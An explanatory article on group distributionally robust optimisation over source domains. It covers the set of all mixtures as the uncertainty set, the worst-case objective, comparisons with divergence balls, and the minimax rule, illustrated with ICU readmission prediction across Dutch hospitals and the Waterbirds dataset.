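# Group distributionally robust optimisation over source domains: the set of all mixtures and the worst-case objective

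## What problem is Group DRO meant to solve?

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, trains one prediction rule on labelled data from several populations. It minimises the error on the weighted combination of those populations on which the rule does worst, whereas ordinary training minimises the average error over all the data. People use it when they expect to apply the rule somewhere other than where the data came from, or when they do not want the rule to do badly on a small population in order to do well on a large one. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers developed the idea in several ways between 2015 and 2019. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists more recent uses: choosing the mix of text for pre-training language models, fitting models to the preferences of different groups of people, and distillation,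 in which one model learns from the outputs of another.

### A model moves to a new hospital

A patient who leaves intensive care too early may be readmitted within days or die on the ward. In *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, Dam, de Bruin and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict either event within seven days of discharge. They pooled records from two Dutch teaching hospitals, OLVG in Amsterdam (19,417 patients) and Maasstad in Rotterdam (10,092), to train the model, then tested it on patients from a third hospital, the Amsterdam University Medical Center.

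OLVG and Maasstad are the *source domains* here, the populations that supply labelled training data. The university hospital is the *target domain*, the population on which someone will use the predictor. Dam and colleagues knew the outcomes of the university hospital's patients, so they could test the pooled model against them. Group DRO is meant for the harder and more common case where nobody has data from the target domain at training time.

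Write $X$ for the inputs (52 features of each patient, among them albumin level and oxygen therapy) and $Y$ for the outcome. Each of $L$ sources has a *joint distribution* $P_l$, which fixes how often every combination of inputs and outcome occurs there. The target has its own joint distribution, $Q$. A predictor $f$ turns inputs into a prediction, and a *loss* puts a number on how bad that prediction was once the outcome is known. The *risk* of $f$ on source $l$ is its expected loss there:

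$$R_l(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P_l}\big[\mathrm{loss}(f(X),Y)\big].$$

Two hospitals can differ in two ways. *Covariate shift* is a difference in the distribution of inputs. For example, Maasstad does no cardiac surgery, while cardiac patients fill much of the other two units. *Conditional shift* is a difference in the distribution of outcomes given inputs, so the same chart can mean a different risk at each hospital. The cardiac patients show signs of conditional shift. A model trained only at OLVG predicted an average risk of 4.7% for OLVG's own cardiac patients, close to the true 4.3%, but 8.5% for the university hospital's, where the true figure was 2.2%. Error on unfamiliar charts could account for some of that gap, but it is hard to explain by covariate shift alone why patients whose charts looked worse had better outcomes. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) points out that many methods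 assume there is no conditional shift, whereas Group DRO allows its sources to differ in both ways at once.

Models that predict patient deterioration in intensive care often perform worse at a new hospital. Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, reviewed 572 studies of such models. Only 84 included a test at a new hospital. The review measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient who deteriorates above a random patient who does not. AUROC fell by 0.037 on average at the new hospital, and by more than 0.05 in about half of the studies.

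### What pooling the records does

The standard way to train on several sources is *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM): put all the records together and minimise the average loss. If source $l$ supplied $n_l$ of the $n$ records, that average estimates

$$\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{n_l}{n}\,R_l(f),$$

which is the risk of $f$ on a *mixture* of the sources, a weighted average of their distributions with weights $n_l/n$. In the Dutch pool OLVG has a weight of about 66% and Maasstad 34%. Those numbers record how many patients passed through each unit. They carry no information about where anyone will use the model.

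Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, asked why this particular mixture should be the target. They studied federated learning, in which many phones or other devices jointly train a model while each device keeps its own data. Whether a phone takes part depends on factors such as whether it is charging and has a connection, so the mixture weights can be close to accidental.

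In an example that extends one of theirs, patients at two hospitals have identical charts. All of the patients at hospital 1 return to intensive care, and half of those at hospital 2 do. The model cannot distinguish them, so it must give them all the same probability $p$ of returning. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. If hospital 1 supplied a share $w$ of the records, then a fraction $w + (1-w)/2 = (1+w)/2$ of the pooled patients returned. Average log loss is smallest when the prediction equals the observed frequency, so ERM sets $p = (1+w)/2$.

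| Share of records from hospital 1 | ERM's prediction $p$ | Risk at hospital 1 | Risk at hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.52 |

The patients are the same in all three rows, and only the amount of paperwork from each hospital changes, yet the risk at hospital 2 more than doubles. A prediction of 0.5 would give a risk of 0.69 at both hospitals, and no other prediction keeps the larger of the two risks that low. Mohri and colleagues calculate that the larger risk in the middle row exceeds this minimum by $\log(2/\sqrt{3})$, or about 0.14. More data would not remove this excess, because the calculation already uses the true distributions.

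The ERM solution does not always depend on the proportions. If every source has the same distribution of outcomes given inputs, and the model is flexible enough to represent it, ERM with plenty of data finds that distribution whatever the weights. The weights matter for a flexible model only under conditional shift, but covariate shift is enough to make them matter for a restricted model, such as a straight line fitted to a curve, because the best line depends on where most of the patients are.

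In *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated two sources and varied the first source's share of the records from 10% to 90%. ERM's worst-case risk changed with the share, while Group DRO's stayed roughly level. Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) used real text in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, training one language model on Yelp reviews and another on a mixture of 10% Yelp reviews and 90% newswire. On reviews, the first model had a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 32, and the second had 43.

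### The worst-case objective

If the right weights are unknown, one option is *distributionally robust optimisation*, which does not require guessing them. It starts with a set of distributions that the target might plausibly be, called the *uncertainty set*, and looks for the decision whose worst result over that set is least bad. According to the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), the idea is usually credited to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known.

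Minimising the worst-case risk over a set of distributions is attractive because it gives an easily proved guarantee. If the target is in the set, its risk is at most the worst risk over the set, even if we don't know which member it is. The usefulness of this guarantee depends on the choice of set. A small set may not contain the target, while a very large one reduces the predictor's accuracy by guarding against populations that will never occur.

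A common choice is a ball: all distributions within some distance of the training distribution. As Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, observe, a ball captures uncertainty around a single population and makes no use of the fact that the data came from several. Group DRO takes the set of all mixtures of the sources. Its solution is

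$$f^{*} = \arg\min_{f}\ \max_{q}\ \sum_{l=1}^{L} q_l\,R_l(f),$$

where $q$ ranges over the *simplex*, that is, all lists of $L$ non-negative weights that sum to one. In words: for each candidate predictor, find the mixture on which its risk is highest, then choose the predictor for which that highest risk is lowest. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, so the inner maximum is simply the risk on the predictor's worst source.

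Group DRO replaces the fixed weights $n_l/n$ in the ERM formula with a maximum over all possible weights, so a source with few records counts as much as one with many. In the two-hospital example, it predicts 0.5 whatever the share $w$. Record counts still matter in practice, but only because a small sample gives a poor estimate of $R_l(f)$.

### Groups that are places and groups that are cells

Much of the literature on Group DRO defines groups within a single dataset, rather than treating separate sources such as hospitals as the groups. One dataset that *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) divides this way is Waterbirds, which consists of photographs of birds placed on new backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land, so a classifier can do well by relying on the background. The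 label (waterbird or landbird) and the background (water or land) together give four groups. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. *Not Safe for All* (2026), an audit of safety filters for image generators, similarly divides text prompts into twelve groups by dialect and toxicity label.

The formula and everything above still hold when the distribution within a cell replaces the distribution of a hospital, but a mixture means something different. A mixture of hospitals is a patient population drawn from them in new proportions, with each hospital contributing both its patients who return and those who do not. Mixing the cells of Waterbirds changes how common waterbirds are and how often they appear in front of water. Some of these mixtures weaken the link between bird and background and others reverse it, which is what we want in order to stop a classifier from relying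 on that link.

Every image in a single cell also has the same label, so a rule that always predicts "waterbird" makes no mistakes on waterbirds on land. The problem is difficult only because one rule must work for all four cells. By contrast, prediction within a single hospital is already difficult, since even the best predictor for that hospital has some remaining risk.

The mixture assumption is also more plausible for the bird pictures than for the hospitals. Any collection of such bird pictures is a mixture of the four cells, provided that the pictures within each cell look like the training ones. A new hospital's patients do not come from the old hospitals, so treating it as a mixture of them is an assumption that may be false. In *WILDS*, a collection of benchmark datasets, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) distinguish *subpopulation shift*, where the test groups all occur in training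 but in different proportions, from *domain generalisation*, where the test domains are absent from training. They describe Group DRO as a method developed for subpopulation shift, so extending it to unseen hospitals needs a separate justification.

### Where the method came from

The oldest direct ancestor, *Maximin Effects in Inhomogeneous Large-Scale Data* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2015), comes from statistics and studies linear regression in which the coefficients vary across the data. Meinshausen and Bühlmann tried to forecast the euro–dollar exchange rate a minute ahead from 60 predictors. Even with more than half a million training observations, pooled least squares worked very well only early in the training period, then gradually declined and did much worse on later data. They instead chose the coefficients that explain the most variance in the worst group of observations, using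 three consecutive blocks of time as the groups.

In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) studied a widely used kind of ball around the training distribution. They proved that, in classification, training against the worst case in the ball tends to produce the classifier that is best for the training distribution itself. The ball lets the weight of every data point change separately, so the worst case puts more weight on the points that already have high loss. To avoid this, they had the user sort the training data into groups and allowed only the proportions of the groups to change.

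In 2019 Mohri and colleagues asked what federated learning should target, and proposed the worst case over mixtures of clients. The same year Oren and colleagues applied the idea to the topics of a text corpus. They chose topics because robustness to arbitrary sets of sentences had proved too cautious, since the hardest sentences to predict include ungrammatical ones. Sagawa and colleagues then applied the method to large neural networks that can fit their training data perfectly. They called it group DRO, which became the usual name. They credited the setting to Hu and colleagues and to Oren and colleagues, and mentioned maximin regression as a related framework.

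These five works differ in what they require the user to know and in how far they let the target move.

| Work | Where the groups come from | What may change in the target |
|---|---|---|
| Meinshausen and Bühlmann | Known groups, or blocks or subsets that the analyst picks | The regression coefficients; the inputs keep one distribution throughout |
| Hu and colleagues | The user, who may sort by class, sub-category, time or place | Group proportions, within a set distance of those in training |
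| Mohri and colleagues | Each client, or cluster of clients, with a labelled sample from each | Client proportions, either without limit or within a chosen subset |
| Oren and colleagues | An algorithm that clusters sentences into topics | Topic proportions, with a cap on how far any topic may grow |
| Sagawa and colleagues | A group label on every training example, which the model does not get at test time | Group proportions, without limit |

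None of the five trains on data from the target. Group DRO over source domains, the version with hospitals, needs a labelled sample from every source, with each record's source identified, and it places no limit on how the sources' proportions can change. Guo and colleagues propose a variant, conditional Group DRO, that adds unlabelled inputs from the target and mixes only the sources' distributions of outcomes given inputs.

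## Which distributions does the uncertainty set contain, and which of them is the worst?

Formally, the set of mixtures that Group DRO guards against is

$$\mathcal{U}=\Big\{\,\sum_{l=1}^{L} q_l P_l \;:\; q_1,\dots,q_L \ge 0,\ \sum_{l=1}^{L} q_l = 1 \Big\},$$

the *convex hull* of the sources. To draw a patient from the mixture with weights $q$, pick a hospital at random, giving hospital $l$ probability $q_l$, then pick one of that hospital's patients at random. The chart and the outcome come from the same patient, so a mixture never pairs a chart from one hospital with an outcome from another.

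### Inputs and outcomes move together

Write $p_l(x)$ for the density of the inputs at source $l$. The input density of a mixture is the weighted average of the source densities, $p_q(x)=\sum_l q_l\,p_l(x)$. The distribution of outcomes given inputs is also a weighted average, but its weights depend on $x$. Dividing the joint density $\sum_l q_l\,p_l(x)\,P_l(y\mid x)$ by $p_q(x)$ gives

$$P_q(y\mid x)=\sum_{l=1}^{L} w_l(x)\,P_l(y\mid x),\qquad w_l(x)=\frac{q_l\,p_l(x)}{\sum_{k} q_k\,p_k(x)}.$$

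By Bayes' rule, $w_l(x)$ is the probability that a patient with chart $x$ came from hospital $l$. If a chart is common at hospital 1 and rare at hospital 2, the outcome rate for that chart in an even mixture of the two is close to hospital 1's rate. *Mixture Domain Adaptation to Improve Semantic Segmentation in Real-World Surveillance* (2022) gives the same formula for images from different cameras. Thudi and Maddison (2024), in *MixMax*, show that under log loss or squared error the best predictor for a mixture combines the best predictors for the sources with weights $w_l(x)$.

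The result can be odd. For example, suppose 75% of hospital 1's patients and 25% of hospital 2's are cardiac patients. Among both cardiac and other patients, 4% return to intensive care at hospital 1 and 12% at hospital 2.

| Weight on hospital 1 | Share of cardiac patients | Return rate, cardiac | Return rate, others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75% | 4% | 4% |
| 75% | 62.5% | 4.8% | 8% |
| 50% | 50% | 6% | 10% |
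| 25% | 37.5% | 8% | 11.2% |
| 0% | 25% | 12% | 12% |

Within each hospital, cardiac patients are as likely to return as other patients, but in every mixture of the two hospitals they return less often than the others, because they are more likely to have come from the safer hospital.

A single set of weights $q$ therefore fixes both the covariate shift and the conditional shift. In the table, a mixture's share of cardiac patients determines its return rates. A hospital where 75% of patients are cardiac and 12% of all patients return would have hospital 1's inputs and hospital 2's outcome rule, and no row of the table would describe it, even if we added rows for intermediate weights. With more sources, several choices of $q$ may give the same inputs, so the inputs may no longer determine the outcome rule, but the set still does not generally contain a distribution that combines one source's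 inputs with another's outcome rule.

The tie disappears in two special cases. If all the sources have the same distribution of outcomes given inputs, every mixture has it too, and only covariate shift remains. If all the sources have the same input distribution, then $w_l(x)=q_l$ for every chart, and a mixture's outcome rule is the weighted average of the sources' rules. Guo and colleagues point out that when the target shares that input distribution too, Group DRO and conditional Group DRO have the same uncertainty set. Otherwise the two methods usually give different predictors.

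The dependence on $x$ matters when combining ready-made models. In *Algorithms and Theory for Multiple-Source Adaptation*, Hoffman, Mohri and Zhang (2018) studied how to combine accurate predictors, one from each source, to do well on an unknown mixture. They proved that no fixed weighted average of the predictors does well, even in very simple problems. One possible reason is that a model from hospital 1 may be badly wrong about charts that occur only at hospital 2, yet a fixed average gives it the same weight on those charts as on hospital 1's own. Weighting each predictor by how common the record is at its source avoids this. For models that predict probabilities, they showed that some combination of this kind has a loss on every mixture that is barely above the highest loss of any source predictor on its own source.

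### What the set leaves out

Suppose two hospitals record one input, which follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, centred at 0 at hospital 1 and at 4 at hospital 2. The uncertainty set contains every mixture of these two distributions, but it doesn't contain the same normal distribution centred at 2. The only mixture with an average of 2 is the even one, which has two peaks, with a density of 0.20 at 0 and at 4 but only 0.05 at 2. At a hospital centred at 2, about 38% of patients would have a value between 1.5 and 2.5, compared with about 6% at each source hospital and therefore in every mixture. A predictor could be badly wrong about those patients while raising its risk only slightly on any distribution in the set.

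Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, call mixtures "interpolations" of the sources, but they acknowledge that the word has no single agreed meaning. They note that, with a model of how the data arise, one could interpolate the model's parameters instead. For example, interpolating the centre from 0 to 4 would pass through 2.

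The frequency of any event in a mixture lies between its lowest and highest frequencies at the sources, so a target whose frequency falls outside that range is not in the set. For example, an input that never occurs at any source never occurs in a mixture. The same test applies to the average of any measurement. It also works within a subgroup of patients, since a mixture's outcome rate in the subgroup is a weighted average of the sources' rates for that subgroup.

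The Dutch hospitals seem to fail this test. Maasstad has no cardiac surgery patients, so any mixture of the two training hospitals has to take them from OLVG, whose cardiac patients had about twice the university hospital's rate of readmission or death. Unless chance or a difference in who counts as a cardiac patient explains the gap, no choice of weights reproduces the university hospital's distribution. Passing the test would not show that a distribution is a mixture. The normal distribution centred at 2 has an average between those of the sources but is not a mixture of them.

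### Mixtures compared with balls

The shape of a ball around a distribution depends on how one measures distance. For an *f-divergence*, let $r$ be the ratio of the new density to the original density at each record. The divergence is the average of $f(r)$ under the original distribution, where $f$ is convex and $f(1)=0$. Choosing $f(r)=r\log r$ gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Every distribution in such a ball is a reweighting of the original, so it gives no probability to records that were impossible before. The *Wasserstein distance* is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. A Wasserstein ball can therefore include distributions that give probability to records slightly different from any in the original data.

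The table applies these sets to the two normal distributions above, ignoring outcomes. The last row uses the set of all distributions that are close to every source at once, which Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Stochastic Optimization* as another way to use several sources.

| Uncertainty set | Normal centred at 2 | Even mixture | Hospital 2 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
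| Convex hull of both hospitals | No | Yes | Yes |
| Wasserstein ball of radius 2 around hospital 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| KL ball of radius 2 around hospital 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Overlap of Wasserstein balls of radius 2 around each hospital | Yes | Yes | No |

The convex hull of $L$ sources has at most $L-1$ dimensions, so two sources give a line segment and three normally give a triangle. An f-divergence ball around a training set of $n$ records has $n-1$ dimensions, because the weight of every record can change separately. But the hull includes every source, however far apart the sources are, and a ball large enough to include them all also contains many distributions outside the hull.

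In the Waterbirds training set, 56 of the 4,795 images show waterbirds on land. The uniform distribution over those 56 has a KL divergence of $\log(4795/56)$, or about 4.45, from the uniform distribution over the whole training set, so a KL ball around the training set needs at least that radius to include it. Every other set of 56 images has the same divergence, so the ball also includes the 56 images on which a classifier has the highest loss, some of which may be mislabelled. Group DRO includes the waterbirds on land without including arbitrary sets of 56 images. Sagawa and colleagues gave a similar reason for using groups, that a broad ball can lead a model to optimise for implausible distributions.

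The hull is convenient because it has no radius to choose, but Li and colleagues object that its level of conservatism therefore cannot be adjusted, and it can produce overly conservative decisions. The overlap of balls can be less conservative, but they note that choosing its radii requires knowing how far the target is from each source, and that the computation grows exponentially with the number of sources.

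### Why a ball does little for a classifier

Hu and colleagues proved three theorems about training a classifier against an f-divergence ball. The first is that if one classifier makes fewer errors than another on the training distribution, it also has a lower worst-case error rate over the ball, as long as its own worst case is below 100%. The loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, so the worst-case distribution puts as much extra weight on the errors as the radius allows. For a given ball, that weight depends only on how common the errors were in the training distribution, not on which records were misclassified.

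For example, with a KL radius of 0.5, which Hu and colleagues used in their experiments, an error rate of 5% rises to about 38% in the worst case, and one of 10% rises to about 50%. The worst-case error rates are higher, but the ranking is the same. The theorem holds for any kind of model, and for both a finite training set and the true distribution.

In practice people train classifiers on a smoother loss, such as log loss, because the error rate is hard to minimise directly. The second theorem covers this case under the strong assumptions that the model can represent any function, the true training distribution is known, and $f$ is differentiable. The loss must also be *calibrated*, which means that minimising it with such a model gives the most accurate classifier. Most common classification losses are calibrated. Training against the ball then gives the same labels as the most accurate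 classifier for the training distribution, at least for inputs with some weight in the worst case. At least one solution gives those labels for all inputs.

The third theorem applies to limited models and finite data, provided the loss is differentiable and the model outputs a single number, as in binary classification. Any stationary point of the robust training problem (roughly, a place where gradient descent could stop) is also a stationary point of ERM with a *steeper* loss, which penalises large errors more heavily. For the usual convex losses, the steeper loss is also calibrated under a mild condition that always holds for KL divergence.

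So the robust classifier can differ from the ERM one in practice, but it is still aimed at the training distribution and is more sensitive to outliers. In regression, by contrast, people usually care about the same loss in training and in use, so a ball can give real robustness, although outliers remain a problem.

All three proofs need each record's weight to vary separately, so they fail when the records in a group must keep the same relative weights. Suppose 90% of patients belong to one group and 10% to another. Classifier A has an error rate of 2% on the large group and 30% on the small one, for an average of 4.8%. Classifier B has an error rate of 6% on both. Minimising the worst-case error over an f-divergence ball selects A, which makes fewer errors overall, while Group DRO selects B because its highest group error rate is 6%, compared with 30% for A.

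Hu and colleagues compared the methods on twelve tasks with linear classifiers, measuring the worst error rate when the proportions of the groups could shift by a limited amount. Training against a ball did worse than ERM on nine tasks. Training against shifts in the groups did better than ERM on eleven and about the same on the twelfth. On the *adult* census dataset, with the two classes as groups, the worst-case error rate was 30.4% for both ERM and the ball, and 19.1% for the group method. The average error rate rose from 15.3% with ERM to 18.7% with the group method. The test favours the group method because it uses the kind of shift that method assumes, so the results support the theorems more than any claim about unseen domains.

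### The worst mixture is a single source

Take any predictor $f$. Its risk under a mixture is the integral of its loss with respect to $\sum_l q_l P_l$, and an integral is linear in the distribution. Hence

$$R_q(f)=\sum_{l=1}^{L} q_l\,R_l(f)\ \le\ \max_{l} R_l(f),$$

and putting all the weight on the source with the highest risk turns the inequality into an equality. That completes the proof. It makes no assumption about the type of model, and the loss need not be convex. It needs only finite risks and a loss that scores each record on its own.

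If several sources tie for the highest risk, every mixture of those sources is equally bad. For example, predicting 0.5 for the two hospitals with identical charts has the same risk on every mixture of them. The proof also assumes a fixed predictor. The least favourable mixture, which is the one whose best predictor has the highest risk, can put weight on several sources.

Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude from this result that mixtures add nothing to the optimisation, because minimising the worst risk over all mixtures is the same problem as minimising it over the $L$ sources. That is correct, but it also means that someone who cares only about the $L$ hospitals, and trains for the worst of them, gets a bound on the risk for every mixture of them without extra work. How useful that bound is depends on whether real targets look like mixtures.

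It also makes testing easier. In *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests*, Freni, Fries and colleagues (2025) needed only fresh samples from each source to measure the worst-case risk of several methods over all mixtures in simulations.

The choice of sources affects Group DRO differently from ERM. If a third hospital is exactly a mixture of the first two, adding it leaves the Group DRO problem unchanged, though its records would change the weights in ERM. If a hospital is divided into wards, the new hull contains everything the old one did and usually more, because the hospital is a mixture of its wards. The worst-case risk of any given predictor can then only rise or stay the same.

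Restricting the weights changes the worst case. If no source may have a weight above 70%, for instance, the worst case with two sources is 70% of the worse one and 30% of the other. Hu and colleagues limit the f-divergence between the old and new group proportions. With $f(r)=(r-1)^2$ and a small enough radius $\delta$, the worst-case risk is the average risk plus $\sqrt{\delta}$ times the standard deviation of the risk across groups. For classifier A above, the standard deviation is 8.4 percentage points, so $\delta=0.25$ gives a worst case of $4.8+4.2=9\%$. The distribution that produces it has 75% of its patients from the large group and 25% from the small one, so A is no longer judged on the small group alone. Classifier B still does better, at 6%.

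### Objectives that are not simple averages

Some measures of performance are not linear in the distribution, so the proof above does not apply to them. Fries, Reichstein and colleagues (2026), in *Worst-case low-rank approximations*, study one such case in principal component analysis (PCA), which summarises many measurements by a few combinations of them. They look for combinations that work well for the worst source. One of their measures is the proportion of variance explained, which is the variance that the combinations capture divided by the total variance. This is a ratio of two expectations, so it is not linear in the distribution.

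Suppose the combinations capture 90% of the variance at source 1 (0.9 of 1) and 50% at source 2 (4.5 of 9). For an even mixture, the proportion is $5.4/10=54\%$, well below the 70% that linearity would give, because source 2 contributes most of the variance.

Fries and colleagues remark that the standard Group DRO guarantee over mixtures no longer holds for such ratios. That is true of the standard argument, but the conclusion survives. If source $l$ has the ratio $a_l/b_l$, with $b_l$ positive, the ratio for a mixture is

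$$\frac{\sum_l q_l a_l}{\sum_l q_l b_l}=\sum_l v_l\,\frac{a_l}{b_l},\qquad v_l=\frac{q_l b_l}{\sum_k q_k b_k}.$$

This is still a weighted average of the source ratios, with different weights, so it cannot be worse than the worst of them. Their theorem for these measures implies the same, because the distributions it covers include all the ordinary mixtures. The argument also applies to some familiar measures of a classifier, such as precision, the share of its alarms that are correct.

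The guarantees for PCA go beyond mixtures. PCA depends on the data only through the covariance matrix, which gives the variance of each measurement and how the measurements vary together. For the measures without a ratio, and assuming that every measurement has mean zero, Fries and colleagues prove that one of the sources is still the worst case among all distributions whose covariance matrix is a weighted average of the sources' matrices. These include normal distributions with such a covariance matrix, which are usually not mixtures of the sources. Prediction losses can depend on much more than the covariances, so this extension does not hold for them in general.

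*Regret* is nonlinear for another reason. The regret of $f$ on a distribution is its risk minus the lowest risk that any predictor in the chosen class could reach there, and *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (2022) proposes minimising its worst case instead of the worst-case risk. For a mixture, the lowest attainable risk is $\inf_g \sum_l q_l R_l(g)$. One predictor must serve all the sources in this expression, so it is at least as large as $\sum_l q_l \inf_g R_l(g)$, where each source has its own best predictor. Subtracting the larger number leaves a smaller regret:

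$$\mathrm{Regret}_q(f)\ \le\ \sum_{l=1}^{L} q_l\,\mathrm{Regret}_l(f)\ \le\ \max_l \mathrm{Regret}_l(f).$$

Freni and colleagues prove this for squared error, but these steps do not depend on the loss. Regret is convex in the mixture weights, so it reaches its maximum over the simplex at a corner, which is a single source. Regret can fall to zero between the corners. In the example where all of hospital 1's patients return and half of hospital 2's do, predicting 0.75 has a regret of 0.29 at hospital 1, 0.14 at hospital 2, and zero on the even mixture, where exactly 75% of patients return.

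Regret is convex in the weights, so its maximum over the full simplex can be found by checking the $L$ corners. When the weights are restricted to a more general set, there can be far too many corners to check, and maximising regret can be very hard. *Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) shows that, when unlabelled target inputs are available, the worst-case regret problem is NP-hard for general convex restrictions on the weights. Risk is linear in the weights, so finding its worst case over a convex set is much easier.

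AUROC, the usual measure for hospital risk models, is a true exception. It compares pairs of patients, and in a mixture the two patients can come from different hospitals. Suppose a model gives returning patients a score of 0.2 at hospital 1 and 0.4 at hospital 2, and gives other patients 0.1 at hospital 1 and 0.3 at hospital 2. Its AUROC is 1 at each hospital. If half of the patients at each hospital return, then in an even mixture a quarter of the pairs match a returning patient from hospital 1 with a non-returning patient from hospital 2. The model wrongly scores the returning patient lower in all of these pairs, so its AUROC on the mixture is 0.75. The lowest AUROC at any source is therefore not a lower bound on the AUROC of a mixture, which has to be calculated on the combined patients.

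## Why is the solution a minimax prediction rule, and what does it predict?

Group DRO's solution $f^*$ is a *minimax rule* by definition, because no other predictor has a lower worst-case risk over the mixtures. Under fairly mild conditions, $f^*$ is also the best predictor for one particular mixture of the sources. This second property is more useful for working out what $f^*$ predicts.

### A game between a learner and an adversary

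Mohri and colleagues describe their method as a game between a learner, who chooses a predictor $f$, and an adversary called "nature", who chooses mixture weights $q$. The learner then loses $\sum_l q_l R_l(f)$ and the adversary gains the same amount, so the game is *zero-sum*.

In Group DRO the learner moves first, and the adversary picks the worst mixture for the chosen $f$. If the adversary had to move first, the learner could respond with the best predictor for that mixture. Moving second can't hurt, so

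$$\max_{q}\,\min_{f}\,\sum_{l=1}^{L} q_l R_l(f)\ \le\ \min_{f}\,\max_{q}\,\sum_{l=1}^{L} q_l R_l(f)=V.$$

The two sides can differ. Suppose all patients at two hospitals have identical charts, everyone at hospital 1 returns to intensive care, and nobody at hospital 2 does. The predictor must answer "returns" or "does not return", and the loss is 1 for a wrong answer. If the learner moves first, either answer is wrong for every patient at one hospital, so $V=1$. If the adversary moves first, the learner can predict the more common outcome in the chosen mixture and be wrong for at most half the patients.

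A *minimax theorem* gives conditions under which the two sides are equal, so the order of moves doesn't matter. John von Neumann proved the first one in 1928. *The Maximum von Neumann Entropy Principle* (2026) states a concise version. Its conditions translate to Group DRO as follows.

| Condition | Does Group DRO meet it? |
|---|---|
| The set of mixtures is convex and compact (closed and bounded) | Always, with finitely many sources |
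| The risk is linear in the mixture weights | Always, if the loss scores each record separately |
| The set of predictors is convex: if it contains $f$ and $g$, it contains the predictor that outputs the average of their predictions | Yes for all functions, or all linear functions; no if the only possible outputs are "returns" and "does not return" |
| The risk is convex in the predictor: averaging two predictors gives a risk no higher than the average of their risks | Yes for log loss and squared error |
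| The risk is continuous and the set of predictors is compact | Depends on the model |

The last condition, compactness of the set of predictors, is not needed for the two sides to be equal, because the set of mixtures is compact. Compactness of the predictors, together with continuity, ensures that some predictor reaches the minimum. Without it, a minimum may not exist, as in logistic regression on perfectly separable data, where the risk keeps falling as the coefficients grow and no finite coefficients are best.

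### Equal risks at the sources that matter

Suppose the two sides are equal and $f^*$ exists. Let $q^*$ be the *least favourable mixture*, the one on which even the best predictor does worst. Then

$$V=\min_f \sum_l q^*_l R_l(f)\ \le\ \sum_l q^*_l R_l(f^*)\ \le\ \max_l R_l(f^*)=V.$$

The chain starts and ends at $V$, so both inequalities are equalities. The first equality means that $f^*$ is a best predictor for $q^*$. The second means that a weighted average of the source risks equals the largest of them, so every source with positive weight has risk $V$, though a source with zero weight may have a lower risk.

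Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, reach the same result through constrained optimisation. They minimise a number $M$ subject to $R_l(f)\le M$ for every source. Each constraint has a multiplier that measures how much the constraint restricts the solution, and these multipliers are the mixture weights. If a source's risk is below $M$, its constraint does not restrict the solution, so the source's weight is zero.

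In an example with a linear classifier and two groups that need different decision boundaries, ERM classified 97% of the majority and 58% of the minority correctly, while group DRO classified 83% and 82% correctly. Group DRO minimises the worst group's risk and does not reward equality itself, so one group can have a lower risk if that does not raise the worst group's risk. The risks end up equal when lowering one group's risk raises the other's.

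Conversely, Słowik and Bottou show that the predictor that minimises the risk on any one mixture, such as ERM's pooled mixture, also minimises the largest value of $R_l(f)-r_l$ over the sources, where $r_l$ is that predictor's own risk on source $l$. Otherwise some other predictor would have a lower risk on every source, and therefore on the mixture. Choosing mixture weights therefore amounts to choosing how much risk to tolerate at each source, and group DRO sets the same tolerance for all of them.

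The equal-risk property can also be used to check a proposed solution. Suppose $f$ is a best predictor for some mixture $q$, has the same risk $c$ on every source with positive weight, and has risk at most $c$ on the rest. No predictor has risk below $c$ on $q$, so none has worst-case risk below $c$, and $f$ is a minimax rule. Such a pair $(f,q)$ is a *saddle point*, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, prove this for general decision problems. The proof does not assume convexity, so the check works even where the minimax theorem does not apply.

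In the earlier hospital example, 4% of patients return at hospital 1 and 12% at hospital 2, whether or not they are cardiac patients. If all the weight is on hospital 2, the best predictor gives every patient a 12% chance of returning. Its log loss is 0.37 at hospital 2 and 0.21 at hospital 1. It passes the check because the loss is higher at the hospital with all the weight. Group DRO therefore predicts three times the true risk for every patient at hospital 1, because hospital 2 is harder to predict and lowering the prediction would increase the loss there.

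### Two examples with a single input

In the earlier example from Mohri and colleagues, every record has the same input, source 1 always has class 1 (all its patients return), and source 2 is split evenly between two classes. The share of class 1 in a mixture ranges from one half to one. An even split is the hardest to predict, so the least favourable mixture puts all its weight on source 2.

The best prediction for source 2 is a probability of 1/2. Its log loss is $\log 2$ on both sources, so it passes the check. Source 1 ties for the highest risk although its weight is zero. With equally many records from each source, ERM predicts 3/4, and its worst-case risk is $\log(4/\sqrt3)$.

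Mohri and colleagues picture $q^*$ as the centre of the set of mixtures, in a geometry that the loss determines, so it need not look central. Here it is at an endpoint, while the pooled mixture is exactly halfway between the sources.

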